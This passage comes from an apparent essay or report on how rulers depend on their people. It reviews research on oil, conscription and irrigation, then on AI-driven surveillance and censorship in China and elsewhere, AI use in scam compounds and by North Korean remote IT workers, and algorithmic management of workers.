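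Reverse causation is a problem here as well. Rich democracies invest more in finding and extracting oil, so democracy can increase oil production. This could make oil look less harmful to democracy than it is, and may help explain why Haber and Menaldo found a slightly positive relationship between the two over the whole period.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of the research, concludes that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, though Ross is one of the main participants in the debate he reviews. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, used several statistical methods and three measures of democracy and freedom, and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person.

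### Why Norway did not become a dictatorship

Andersen and Ross think the claim that oil helps existing dictators stay in power is more credible than the broader claim that oil destroys democracy. They cite studies that found no average effect of oil on countries that were already democratic. Norway is often given as a counterexample, since it has a great deal of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries, but Norwegians had been electing their governments for decades before anyone found oil in the North Sea. Its history is therefore evidence against the broader claim but doesn't contradict the narrower one.

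Norway's institutions may also have affected what the government did with the money. Masi and colleagues (2024) found that income from concentrated resources such as oil weakened governments' ability to collect other taxes, but not in countries where political institutions limited executive power. A government that still needs tax revenue depends on its taxpayers even if it has another source of income.

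Latin America is a more serious problem for the theory. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests a possible reason. If a government can pay for schools and pensions out of oil income, poorer voters have less reason to tax the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear democracy. In the numerical example, a lower tax would leave each ruler with more than 31.25 after extending the vote, so he would be less willing to pay for repression. Income that doesn't depend on people's work can therefore reduce what a wealthy elite would lose under democracy, if the elite can live on its own property and doesn't need to control the oil.

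### Mass armies

Rulers have also needed their subjects as soldiers. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They found that railways made armies much larger, because trains could carry and supply far more men. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could hit distant targets precisely made mass armies less useful, and armies shrank.

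A government that drafts millions of men has a reason to keep them loyal, and it has also taught them to use rifles. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to wider voting rights. In their main analysis, being at war raised the share of people with the vote by about four percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant when they studied the timing of major reforms. They mostly recorded only whether a country was at war, because data on the size of armies do not go back far enough. When they used battlefield deaths per person instead, deadlier wars were associated with wider voting rights in the main analysis, but again not in the analysis of timing.

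The evidence on taxes is somewhat more direct. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Scheve and Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top income tax rates much more than countries that did not. They argue that governments that drafted ordinary men came under pressure to make the rich contribute too. Still, the evidence comes from one enormous war and a small number of countries, whose debts after the war also differed greatly.

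Imperial Germany had a large conscript army, and all men over 25 could vote in national elections. But the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote. Full democracy came only in 1919, after the army had collapsed and revolution threatened. This fits the theory that rulers concede power out of fear better than the theory that they reward soldiers for their service. Causation can also run the other way, since a government may find it easier to draft people who support it.

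Several Western democracies ended the draft in the late twentieth century, and none of them took the vote away from the men they no longer needed as soldiers. Rights can therefore outlast one of the needs that may have helped create them. But these governments still depended on the same men as workers and taxpayers, so the end of the draft is weak evidence of what would happen if a government didn't need its people at all.

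### Irrigation and control of water

Irrigated fields still need farmers, whereas oil replaces taxpayers and precision weapons replace soldiers. Irrigation makes farmers' land more productive, but it can also put their harvest under the control of whoever owns the canal. In dry country, a farmer who loses access to the water can't move elsewhere and rely on rain. A landlord who controls the only water supply may therefore not need to confiscate anything, whereas the abbot of St Albans had to confiscate his tenants' hand mills to make them use his mill.

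In *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017), Jeanet Bentzen, Nicolai Kaarsen and Asger Wingender tested whether dependence on irrigation affected how democratic countries were. Countries whose farming had depended on irrigation scored about six points lower on a 21-point democracy scale than countries where farmers relied on rain, and there was a similar pattern between regions of the same country. They argue that irrigation let landed elites in dry areas monopolize water and good land, which made them strong enough to resist democracy. Consistent with this, land ownership was more unequal where farming depended on irrigation.

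A strong ruler can order people to dig canals, so autocracy might cause irrigation. Bentzen and her colleagues dealt with this by using climate and geography to identify places where farming needed irrigation, whatever their rulers later built. This handles reverse causation well, but dry places may differ from wet ones in other ways that affect politics. Many dry places are also close together, in the Middle East, North Africa and Central Asia, and share religions, former empires and in some cases oil, so they provide fewer independent tests than the number of countries suggests. The comparison within countries helps with shared national history, but it can't rule out other differences between desert and rainy regions.

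## Studies of AI surveillance and political control

A ruler who wants to know what people are planning has to watch nearly everyone, which took an enormous amount of labor before computers. AI can do some of this work, so researchers have begun to study whether it makes repression cheaper and what governments do as a result.

### What it took to watch East Germany

In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 85,000 regular employees and 175,000 unofficial informers (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch 2016, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*). Together they made up just over 1.5 percent of the population. A force of the same relative size in China would have about 22 million people.

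The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues. Some believed in socialism and others wanted favors, but in a 1967 survey, 23 percent of informers said they had joined because of pressure. Their reports could make a student lose a university place or a teacher lose a job, and some of the people they reported went to prison.

Lichter and colleagues studied how Stasi spying affected people after Germany reunified in 1990. The Stasi did not recruit informers at random, so simply comparing counties would be misleading. But its regional offices chose their own strategies. Magdeburg, for example, had 8 percent of the population but 17 percent of the tapped telephone calls. The government in East Berlin set economic and social policy for the whole country, so counties on opposite sides of a regional border could have different numbers of informers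 under otherwise similar policies.

People in places with heavier spying later trusted strangers less, had fewer close friends and volunteered less. They also earned less and were more likely to be unemployed or move away. Lichter and colleagues estimate that reducing spying from the level of a heavily watched county (the 75th percentile) to that of a lightly watched one (the 25th) would lower long-run unemployment by 0.84 percentage points. The published article, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), uses a partly different method and also finds lasting damage to trust.

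A government that relies on informers therefore makes its society poorer and more suspicious, in addition to giving the informers wages and favors. The study does not measure how well the spying protected the regime, which collapsed in 1989 despite having a quarter of a million watchers.

### Whether people mind software less than informers

Replacing informers with software might reduce resentment of a ruler as well as save labor. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) argues that people find digital surveillance less offensive than informers because no friend or neighbor has to betray them. In an experiment, more than 500 students at two Chinese universities read about digital surveillance, informers or neither, in connection with a campus issue.

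Students who read about informers trusted other people less and considered the government less legitimate. Reading about digital surveillance had only a small effect on trust and no statistically significant effect on legitimacy. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to protest, mainly because they expected fewer others to join them.

Students who have just read that the authorities are watching them have a reason to give loyal answers, so the experiment may understate their resentment. But students who read about informers had a similar reason and still reported seeing the government as less legitimate.

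Xu also used a national survey that was under way in August 2015, when explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people. Online surveillance and censorship increased tenfold immediately afterward. People who answered after the explosions had less confidence in free speech and in petitioning the government than people who answered just before, but they trusted each other just as much. The accident itself could have reduced confidence in the government, but Xu finds that people felt less secure about speaking and petitioning in provinces with more surveillance capacity, which suggests that surveillance mattered too.

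### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on whether AI helps a government prevent protest. They collected records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news stories. They also collected 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 in which police and other public security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

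Police in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, the number of police contracts for facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some other change, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that depended on the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a given city join in that day. An algorithm picked the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest, and police purchases also rose after unrest predicted in this way. Adjusting for local income and government revenue, which bad weather can also affect, made little difference.

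The effect of the purchases is harder to measure because police buy the most where they face the most unrest. A simple comparison of cities might therefore have made facial recognition seem to cause protest. The researchers instead tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger reduced that effect by about a quarter.

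The effect of the weather fell by about half where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests that the reduction came from the ability to identify people in the footage. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and banks had no significant effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect modern or well-run city governments.

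These estimated reductions of a quarter or a half apply only to incidents that depend on the weather, not to all unrest. People who stay home because of a thunderstorm may be less determined than those who would protest in a serious crisis. The estimate for facial recognition without cameras is also imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 percent level in the basic analysis, though it is somewhat stronger after adjustment for population.

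Police departments did not buy facial recognition at random. A department that buys it may also threaten organizers or recruit informers, which would not appear in the contracts. Beraja and colleagues found much the same result after adjusting for police hiring and past unrest, but they could not adjust for everything police do.

The study also cannot show whether people protest less because they are more content or because they are afraid. News stories record protests, not the grievances of people who stay at home. Beraja told MIT News, in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, that the technology seems "effective in chilling unrest", which could be true even if people are just as angry as before.

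Facial recognition also saved some police labor. Departments hired fewer people one year after buying it, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks rather than on patrol. The software substituted for patrol officers and complemented the desk officers who analyzed its output. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, it lowered the cost of coercion, although the police still needed many people.

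### How police contracts improved the software

Dictatorships often discourage innovation, partly because an inventor who becomes rich may lose everything to the government. In China, police contracts partly offset this risk for facial recognition companies by giving them money and large amounts of data to train their software.

Beraja and colleagues followed companies that won their first police contract in a place with above-average recent unrest. Over the next two years, these companies registered about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers. The companies gained more than those that won contracts from other government agencies in places with similar unrest, so good relations with local officials are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Police contractors were also 3 to 4 percentage points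 more likely to begin exporting, a large increase in an industry where very few companies exported.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other. Unrest leads police to buy AI, their contracts help companies improve it, and AI makes further unrest less likely. The study provides evidence for each step, but it does not test whether the additional software resulting from these contracts reduced unrest further. The cycle may also slow itself down. If facial recognition prevents protests, police who buy it in response to protests will have less reason to buy more, unless they keep buying as a precaution.

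The number of registered products is also an imperfect measure of progress. The results hold when Beraja and colleagues count only new products and major upgrades, but the researchers cannot tell whether facial recognition drew engineers away from other kinds of AI. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

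In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers who can repress people more easily make fewer concessions. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) gives a more specific reason to expect this. A dictator usually does not know who his most determined opponents are, because people hide their opinions from a government that might punish them. He can give benefits to everyone so that moderate critics have less reason to join a protest, or he can arrest the organizers if he can find them.

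Suppose 100 people in a county of 100,000 would organize a protest, and holding one person costs the government 10,000 yuan a year. If police know only that the organizers are among 5,000 suspects, holding them all costs 50 million yuan. Giving every resident 100 yuan costs 10 million, so welfare is cheaper. If software identifies the 100 organizers, holding them costs 1 million, and the government can save money by cutting welfare and arresting them.

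Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that China introduced at different times in different places. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations, and included tools for monitoring the internet. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip.

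About 40 prefectures had completed this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Counties in the early group spent an estimated 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts in 2006 and 2007 than they otherwise would have, depending on the method. These budgets mostly excluded the cost of the system itself.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Police there detained about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, a large increase given that the average for all counties was 0.13. By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and others had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the activists, or that activists had learned to hide.

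The evidence that surveillance replaced concessions is weaker. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in counties with the early system, but education spending did not clearly differ. The shortfall in welfare and agricultural spending was about 60 percent larger than the additional spending on security, so higher security spending cannot explain all of it. Welfare and agricultural spending still rose, so local governments slowed the growth of concessions rather than ending them. The spending data also end only two years after the first phase.

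Pilot counties with street cameras had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected and harvested less grain, cotton and oilseed. Xu treats harvests as a sign of government support for farming, but city cameras seem an unlikely reason for a smaller cotton crop. Some of these counties may have been losing farmland to growing towns.

The arrests and budgets support the view that better information leads a government to use more targeted repression and probably to make fewer concessions. But the early system relied mostly on databases and identity checks, so the spending results are not specifically about AI.

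### Sales of surveillance AI to other governments

A government without its own AI industry can buy surveillance AI from another country. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) finds that China exports substantially more of it than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy it, especially after unrest at home.

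In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues found no similar pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technologies from China. The pattern is therefore unlikely to arise just because these governments trade more with China in general.

Political institutions also tended to deteriorate in the countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, and these countries were less likely to become mature democracies. The AI may not have caused this. Beraja and colleagues write on interest.co.nz that a government seeking more control may import AI and undermine elections at the same time. Some of these governments also imported military technology. Comparing them with similar governments that could not obtain the AI would better isolate its effect.

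Software exports may also help China monitor people who have left. According to *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), a Global Issues interview about Chinese surveillance, China is spreading software that monitors public opinion in minority languages to countries in its Belt and Road investment program. The interviewee says this extends Chinese censorship to Tibetans and Uyghurs abroad.

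### Language models that read for the censor

Police can use facial recognition to identify people in a square, but not to learn what they wrote to each other beforehand. Older software could search messages for banned words, but a person had to read anything ambiguous. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do much of this reading.

Suppose a million people each write 1,000 words of messages a day. A censor who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words a day, so the government would need more than 8,000 censors to read every message once. A language model that costs $1 per million words could process the same messages for $1,000 a day.

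*The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, combines tests of Chinese language models with case studies, government purchasing documents, company filings and job advertisements. It finds that the Chinese Communist Party uses language models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The party has also created a market in which private companies compete to develop censorship tools.

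China uses AI for much more than deleting posts. Yeung's CNN article on the ASPI report, *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, describes systems that predict demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods. StratNews Global, citing the same report, says officials encourage judges to use AI to recommend verdicts and sentences as well as for paperwork. The government has also paid for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor what people say in those languages. These models presumably reduce its need for trusted people who know the languages.

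Governments can also use AI to control what people learn. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes how political requirements are becoming part of the design of Chinese AI systems. When a chatbot refuses to discuss a massacre, it restricts information without a censor having to delete a post. After a Politburo meeting in late 2025, the analyst Bill Bishop wrote that China's leaders had begun to treat AI as a "functional instrument of social control", according to Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025).

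Current language models are good enough for much of the work of surveillance. They can translate, summarize and sort messages, describe photographs, and often recognize criticism that avoids banned words. Predicting who will protest is much harder. Purchasing documents and job advertisements are good evidence of what agencies want and what companies offer, but not of how often the predictions are right.

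Inaccurate surveillance systems can still help a government repress people. An official who faces no penalty for detaining the wrong person may act on a poor prediction, and people who believe the system works may keep quiet even if it doesn't. Accuracy matters more where a wrongly detained person can challenge the detention in court.

### Similar systems in democracies

Democratic governments use surveillance AI too. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems from design to daily use.

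| Country | System | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Flock Safety | Reads license plates |
| United Kingdom | Live facial recognition vans | Compares faces in public with a watchlist |
| Netherlands | SlimmeCheck | Screens welfare applications |
| Israel | Lavender | Marks people as suspected militants for the military |
| China | Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Combines data on people in Xinjiang and flags some for police |
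| Russia | Sfera | Recognizes faces in the Moscow metro |

Sania and colleagues found many of the features that make such systems dangerous in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. Governments reused administrative data for policing or political punishment, and some systems recorded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups. Rules often failed to deter misuse, and the people assigned to check the AI's output did not always do so.

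Oversight failed in both centralized and shared systems. Security agencies and armies could run centralized systems with little outside review. When many agencies and companies shared a system, each was responsible for only part of it, so it was hard to hold anyone to account. A license plate network that many local police departments use could therefore escape scrutiny even though no single ruler controls it.

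Sania and colleagues chose the six systems partly because enough public information existed about each, and they did not compare the scale of the harm, so the study does not show that the systems are equally harmful. A British driver who objects to a facial recognition van can complain to a newspaper, vote against the government or sue the police, while a Uyghur in Xinjiang has no comparable protection. The study is stronger evidence that democracies have tools a future government could misuse than that they already use these tools as China does.

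### Evasion, bad information and other limits

People can avoid some surveillance by meeting in person and leaving few digital traces. The interview in Global Issues recommends both to Chinese activists but says neither is foolproof. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, works in China only through a virtual private network (VPN), a tool for getting around internet blocks. Using a VPN is technically illegal, and the authorities increasingly detect it. In Xinjiang, surveillance is so pervasive that individual precautions offer little protection.

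Repression can also make the information a government collects less reliable. Xu notes that people who expect punishment hide their opinions more carefully, so surveillance may leave a dictator less well informed in the long run. Language models would not necessarily solve this problem, because a model can accurately summarize millions of cautious messages and still miss what the people who wrote them think. Governments can reduce the problem by keeping arrests quiet, but then the arrests frighten fewer people.

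Rulers still depend on the people who build and run the systems. Xu argues that digital surveillance makes a dictator less dependent on soldiers and a large secret police, either of which might turn against him. Engineers and suppliers become more important. Chinese political prisoners have alleged in lawsuits that China's Golden Shield Project used networking equipment from the American company Cisco. A government can keep a few thousand engineers loyal more easily than millions of informers, but one engineer with access to a central database could do far more damage than one informer.

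Laws have limited surveillance in some democracies. After Edward Snowden revealed secret American programs in 2013, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which Xu says significantly curtailed the government's sweeping surveillance of phone calls. The reform depended on a leak, a free press and a legislature that could overrule the security agencies. The law applied to particular programs and did not stop local police from buying new tools later.

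The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* argues that leaders without such legal limits still have to weigh digital repression against public backlash and damage to their reputation. If Xu is right that people resent software less than informers, however, fear of backlash may restrain these leaders less than it would have restrained the Stasi.

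*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) presents a formal model in which new technology helps both opponents trying to organize and a government trying to stop them in advance. It finds that technological progress may strengthen the government. Citizens can still use digital technology against their governments, as protesters in Cairo's Tahrir Square did with social media in 2011, but the model shows that better communication does not guarantee them an advantage. This result depends on the model's assumptions.

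Researchers and journalists can also use AI to investigate governments. Beraja and colleagues used automated analysis of news stories to count incidents of unrest in China, and trained a neural network to sort thousands of software products by customer and purpose. Such work can expose what the police are buying, but it requires public records. The purchasing contracts they studied came from a database run by China's Ministry of Finance, which could stop publishing them.

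## Reports of AI in forced and closely monitored work

The people who run Southeast Asia's scam compounds and North Korea's software teams use AI to make money from other people's work, whereas police who buy facial recognition mostly want people to obey. These operations are the clearest current cases for asking whether AI makes coerced workers more valuable or replaces them. Many lawful employers also use software to direct and check work, but their workers can usually quit.

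### How scam compounds hold people

A scam compound is a guarded site where people defraud strangers online, often through fake romances or investments. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in the industry. Most took the job because someone lied to them about the work or the conditions.

The office interviewed 19 people who had been in compounds in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, the Philippines or the United Arab Emirates. They described locked gates and workdays of 16 to 19 hours, and the operators had taken most of their passports. All had suffered or seen severe violence. One man said that managers put people who missed their monthly targets in tanks of water for hours.

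Debt also keeps people there. A Bangladeshi man had to sign an 18-month contract that required him to make $200,000 for the company. Workers who miss their targets owe the compound money, and some families have received ransom demands of $30,000 or more. Leaving is also dangerous, because some police officers take payments from managers and many people who get out go straight into immigration detention.

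Compounds also buy people. In 2024 a recruiter sold an Indian man to one in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, for $5,000, according to BusinessWorld's *Inside Southeast Asia's scam compounds* (2026). OHCHR cites an estimate that the industry in the Mekong region is worth more than $43.8 billion a year. Divided among an estimated 300,000 people, that is about $146,000 each, close to the $133,000 a year in the Bangladeshi man's contract. The two estimates may not cover the same area, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that coerced work brings in enough money to pay for many guards.

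The 19 interviews leave out people who are still inside, people who died there and probably most of those who stayed willingly. The interviews' accounts of violence and confinement match dozens of other statements the office reviewed, so they are good evidence of how compounds treat people. They are weaker evidence about AI because compounds restrict movement between floors and contact between departments, and a captive who types messages on one floor may never see how another floor uses software.

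### What AI does in the compounds

According to the UN human rights office (OHCHR), scammers use AI to write scripts, translate, choose targets, fake people's faces and voices, and launder money. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also lists mass messaging and screen monitoring. Companies often advertise these tools on the messaging app Telegram.

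AI translation makes captive workers more valuable, since it lets someone who speaks only Hindi defraud a person in Germany. It could also make more people worth capturing. Language skills still seem to matter, though. In UN News' *Forced online scams*, the head of the UN's migration agency says recruiters still look for good English speakers.

Other uses reduce the labor that coercion requires. Screen monitoring lets one supervisor check many workers. Recruiters also use AI to find captives by searching social media for people who seem short of money or worried about their jobs.

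AI also replaces some of the captives' work. The researcher Ling Li told Fortune (2025) that in some compounds it already writes and sends the first messages to potential victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers interviewed 145 insiders and found that 87 percent of the labor in romance scams consists of routine conversation that AI could take over. The researchers also compared AI agents with human operators in long conversations, without telling participants which they were talking to, and concluded that it may be possible to automate these scams fully.

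If AI took over that 87 percent and nothing else changed, a compound with 100 workers would need only 13. But the compound might also talk to many more victims. The table shows how many workers it would need.

| Number of victims in conversation | Workers needed |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 13 |
| 4 times as many | 52 |
| 7.7 times as many | 100 |
| 12 times as many | 156 |

A syndicate would therefore want more captives only if it could find almost eight times as many people to defraud. Cotton planters had a world market that could absorb that kind of growth, but scammers may not, since they compete with each other for victims and people learn to recognize the scam. Until automation gets that far, though, each captive can bring in more money by working with AI.

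The remaining work includes live video calls. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring "AI models" to seal the deal in deepfake video calls* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article, describes job advertisements for people to make about a hundred such calls a day. Experts quoted in Human Trafficking Search's *Women directly in the sites of cyber-slavery traffickers thanks to AI* say that traffickers are increasingly targeting women to fill roles created by the new technology, although managers might prefer to pay people to be charming if Fenoaltea is right that fear is a poor way to get careful work.

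Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraudulent business outside the compounds that combined AI with paid workers. A Chinese studio used the company's Claude models to run a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages, which would have taken nearly 170 people sending 1,000 messages a day each. The studio paid gig workers by the task for video calls and social media follows. It made its money by selling users more messages, which is easier than persuading someone to hand over their savings, so the case doesn't prove that a compound could manage without captives.

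### Whether AI has changed the number of captives

No published evidence settles whether AI has raised or lowered the number of people held in scam compounds. The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) reported in February that AI had not yet reduced trafficking into Southeast Asia. This is evidence against AI rapidly replacing trafficked workers, but trafficking might have grown faster or more slowly without AI. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Gender, technology and trafficking in persons* (2026) also describes a rise in trafficking for forced crime, but it cites a 2024 UN report that is too early to cover the most capable models.

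Police figures are a poor guide because they depend on how often the police raid compounds. About 7,000 people left compounds on the Thai-Myanmar border in just over two weeks in February 2025 because of a crackdown, not because demand for workers had changed. A Reuters article cited by the campaign site We Are Not For Sale said over 5,300 captives were thought to remain near that border in June 2026. Officials also often fail to screen the people they release, so they may record captives as criminals.

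Raids on large scam compounds make it harder to identify AI's effect. The Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech...* (2026) covers a July report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which put losses from scams at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025. The report describes AI-written phishing messages, live deepfake calls and translation. After the raids, many operators moved to villas or other countries. Seong Jae Shin, an analyst at the UN office, said the raids had destroyed the compounds but "none of the operations stopped".

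Operators who move from a compound to a villa have more reason to automate because a villa holds fewer people. Mississippi planters similarly bought machinery after the 1927 flood left them with fewer workers. If the number of captives fell in the next few years, it would be hard to tell how much of the fall was due to AI and how much to the police.

Prices would be better evidence. Compounds buy and sell people, sometimes through online marketplaces, so investigators could compare prices from before and after language models spread. Rising prices would suggest that AI was making captives more valuable, unless captives had become harder to find. In the cotton South, rising slave prices were a similar sign that enslaved people had become more valuable to slaveholders. Falling prices would suggest that AI was replacing captives, unless recruiters were bringing in more people.

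Even full automation might not end the trade in people. A syndicate that pays $5,000 for someone and gets a $30,000 ransom from his family makes a profit without any work from him. AI could also help recruiters find and deceive people, even if it made their labor worthless.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea earns foreign currency from IT workers who take remote jobs under false names. Some live in China, Russia or Southeast Asia, and others work from North Korea. An 11-nation sanctions monitoring team estimated that they typically earn $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025).

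The North Korean state takes most of what its IT workers earn. Ji (2025), in *North Korean IT workers forced into brutal workloads, surveilled 24/7*, reports on interviews with defectors by PSCORE, a human rights group in Seoul. Workers had to hand over 90 to 95 percent of their earnings and got paid only if they met a monthly quota. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) puts the state's share at nearly 90 percent. The U.S. Treasury, in *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, says only that the government reportedly takes the majority, and estimates that the schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024.

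The defectors described shared rooms, one walk a day and software that supervisors forbade them to turn off. Some team leaders hit workers who missed their quotas. These conditions fit the definition of forced labor, even though the workers hold skilled jobs at ordinary companies. PSCORE could interview only people who had escaped, and at least one had joined the service as early as 2012. The interviews are therefore better evidence about coercion than about recent AI.

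Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) reports that North Korean workers have used AI since 2024 to make their schemes larger and more sophisticated. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) claims that many of them can no longer do their jobs without it. About 80 percent of the Claude use in accounts that Anthropic linked to these workers was consistent with holding a job. The workers asked for step-by-step help with basic web pages, and one asked what a smiley made of punctuation marks meant. They still passed technical interviews and did work that satisfied their employers.

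North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which probably limited how many it could deploy. Anthropic concludes that AI has effectively removed this limit and that each worker can probably now hold several jobs at once. If a second job doubled a worker's earnings to $10,000 a month and the state took 90 percent, its monthly income from that worker would rise from $4,500 to $9,000. AI would then strongly complement coerced labor, and most of the gain would go to the state.

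The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which it issued with other governments in July, also reports that the workers increasingly use AI, but says that they "often possess high-level skills". Both accounts could be true of different people. Anthropic sees only the workers who ask Claude for help, and the least skilled probably ask the most. A good programmer may also ask simple questions to save time, or because he is working in a foreign language. Anthropic's evidence therefore shows that some poorly skilled workers can hold these jobs, but not how common they are.

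If Anthropic is right, AI also weakens one reason to free forced workers. Some Prussian lords freed serfs to encourage them to learn skills, but a North Korean official whose workers can program with a chatbot depends less on their willingness to learn. The workers may also have less to offer another employer if they escape, since they never learned to program themselves.

AI has helped North Korea's workers get hired, but it may eventually replace them as well. Web page development made up 61 percent of the activity Anthropic observed, and a company can now give much of that work to an AI agent. None of these reports establishes whether AI has led North Korea to deploy more people or fewer.

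### Monitored workers who can quit

Warehouses, trucking companies and delivery apps use software to assign tasks, time them and sometimes discipline workers, a practice known as algorithmic management. Much of this software is simpler than a language model. It makes workers' effort easier to see, and in theory this leads employers who can use force to use more force. Employers who can't use force have to consider that workers may leave.

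The evidence on pace and injuries is strongest for Amazon's warehouses, where scanners record how fast people work. In December 2024, the staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported that these warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. The staff had also obtained an internal Amazon study that linked faster work to more injuries. Amazon said that another of its teams had found the study invalid, and called the Senate report misleading. Injury rates also depend on the kind of work and how carefully a company records injuries, so the comparison with the industry average does not isolate the effect of monitoring.

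Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers for a 2023 study, and 41 percent said they had been injured on the job, though people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The New York Times reported in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers had been about 150 percent a year even before the pandemic, enough to replace the whole hourly workforce every eight months. High turnover suggests that the work is hard or unpleasant, but also that workers can leave.

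Monitoring does not always achieve its purpose. Since December 2017, the United States has required most long-haul truckers to use electronic devices that log their driving hours, in order to keep tired drivers off the road. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that drivers obeyed the limits on hours more often after the rule took effect, but that accidents did not fall. Drivers for small companies committed more unsafe driving violations such as speeding, probably to make up for lost time. In a 2022 review, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers from many occupations and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance on average, and some evidence that it increased stress.

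Software can also set pay on platforms. In a 2025 study, Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent, and most of the drivers earned less per hour. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not represent all British drivers. Fuel prices and competition also changed over the period. Still, drivers who see only the offer on their screens have trouble telling whether the app is paying them less than before.

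These employers have monopsony power, which can be strong in a town with few other jobs. A driver who turns off the app loses income, but nobody locks him in or sends the police after him, so his work is not forced labor. The same software would be part of a coercive institution if his employer held his passport or the law punished him for leaving.

Some contracts come closer to coercion. Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks studied a large American trucking company that trained new drivers and charged them thousands of dollars if they quit too soon. The contracts reduced quitting and raised the company's profit from training, but Hoffman and Burks estimate that drivers were worse off than they would have been without them. A driver could still quit, though he would owe the money. If he could be imprisoned for the debt, as British workers could be before 1875 for breaking a contract, he would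 be working under coercion.

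## Arguments about advanced AI and concentrated power

Scam compounds hold people captive because AI cannot yet do all of the work. Arguments about advanced AI consider a future in which it could, and in which a government could also run its offices, factories and police with very few people. Some writers expect that rulers and owners would then neglect everyone else. Others fear that a small group would use AI to seize power outright. Critics answer that ordinary people would still own property, vote and have AI of their own.

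### How much work still needs people

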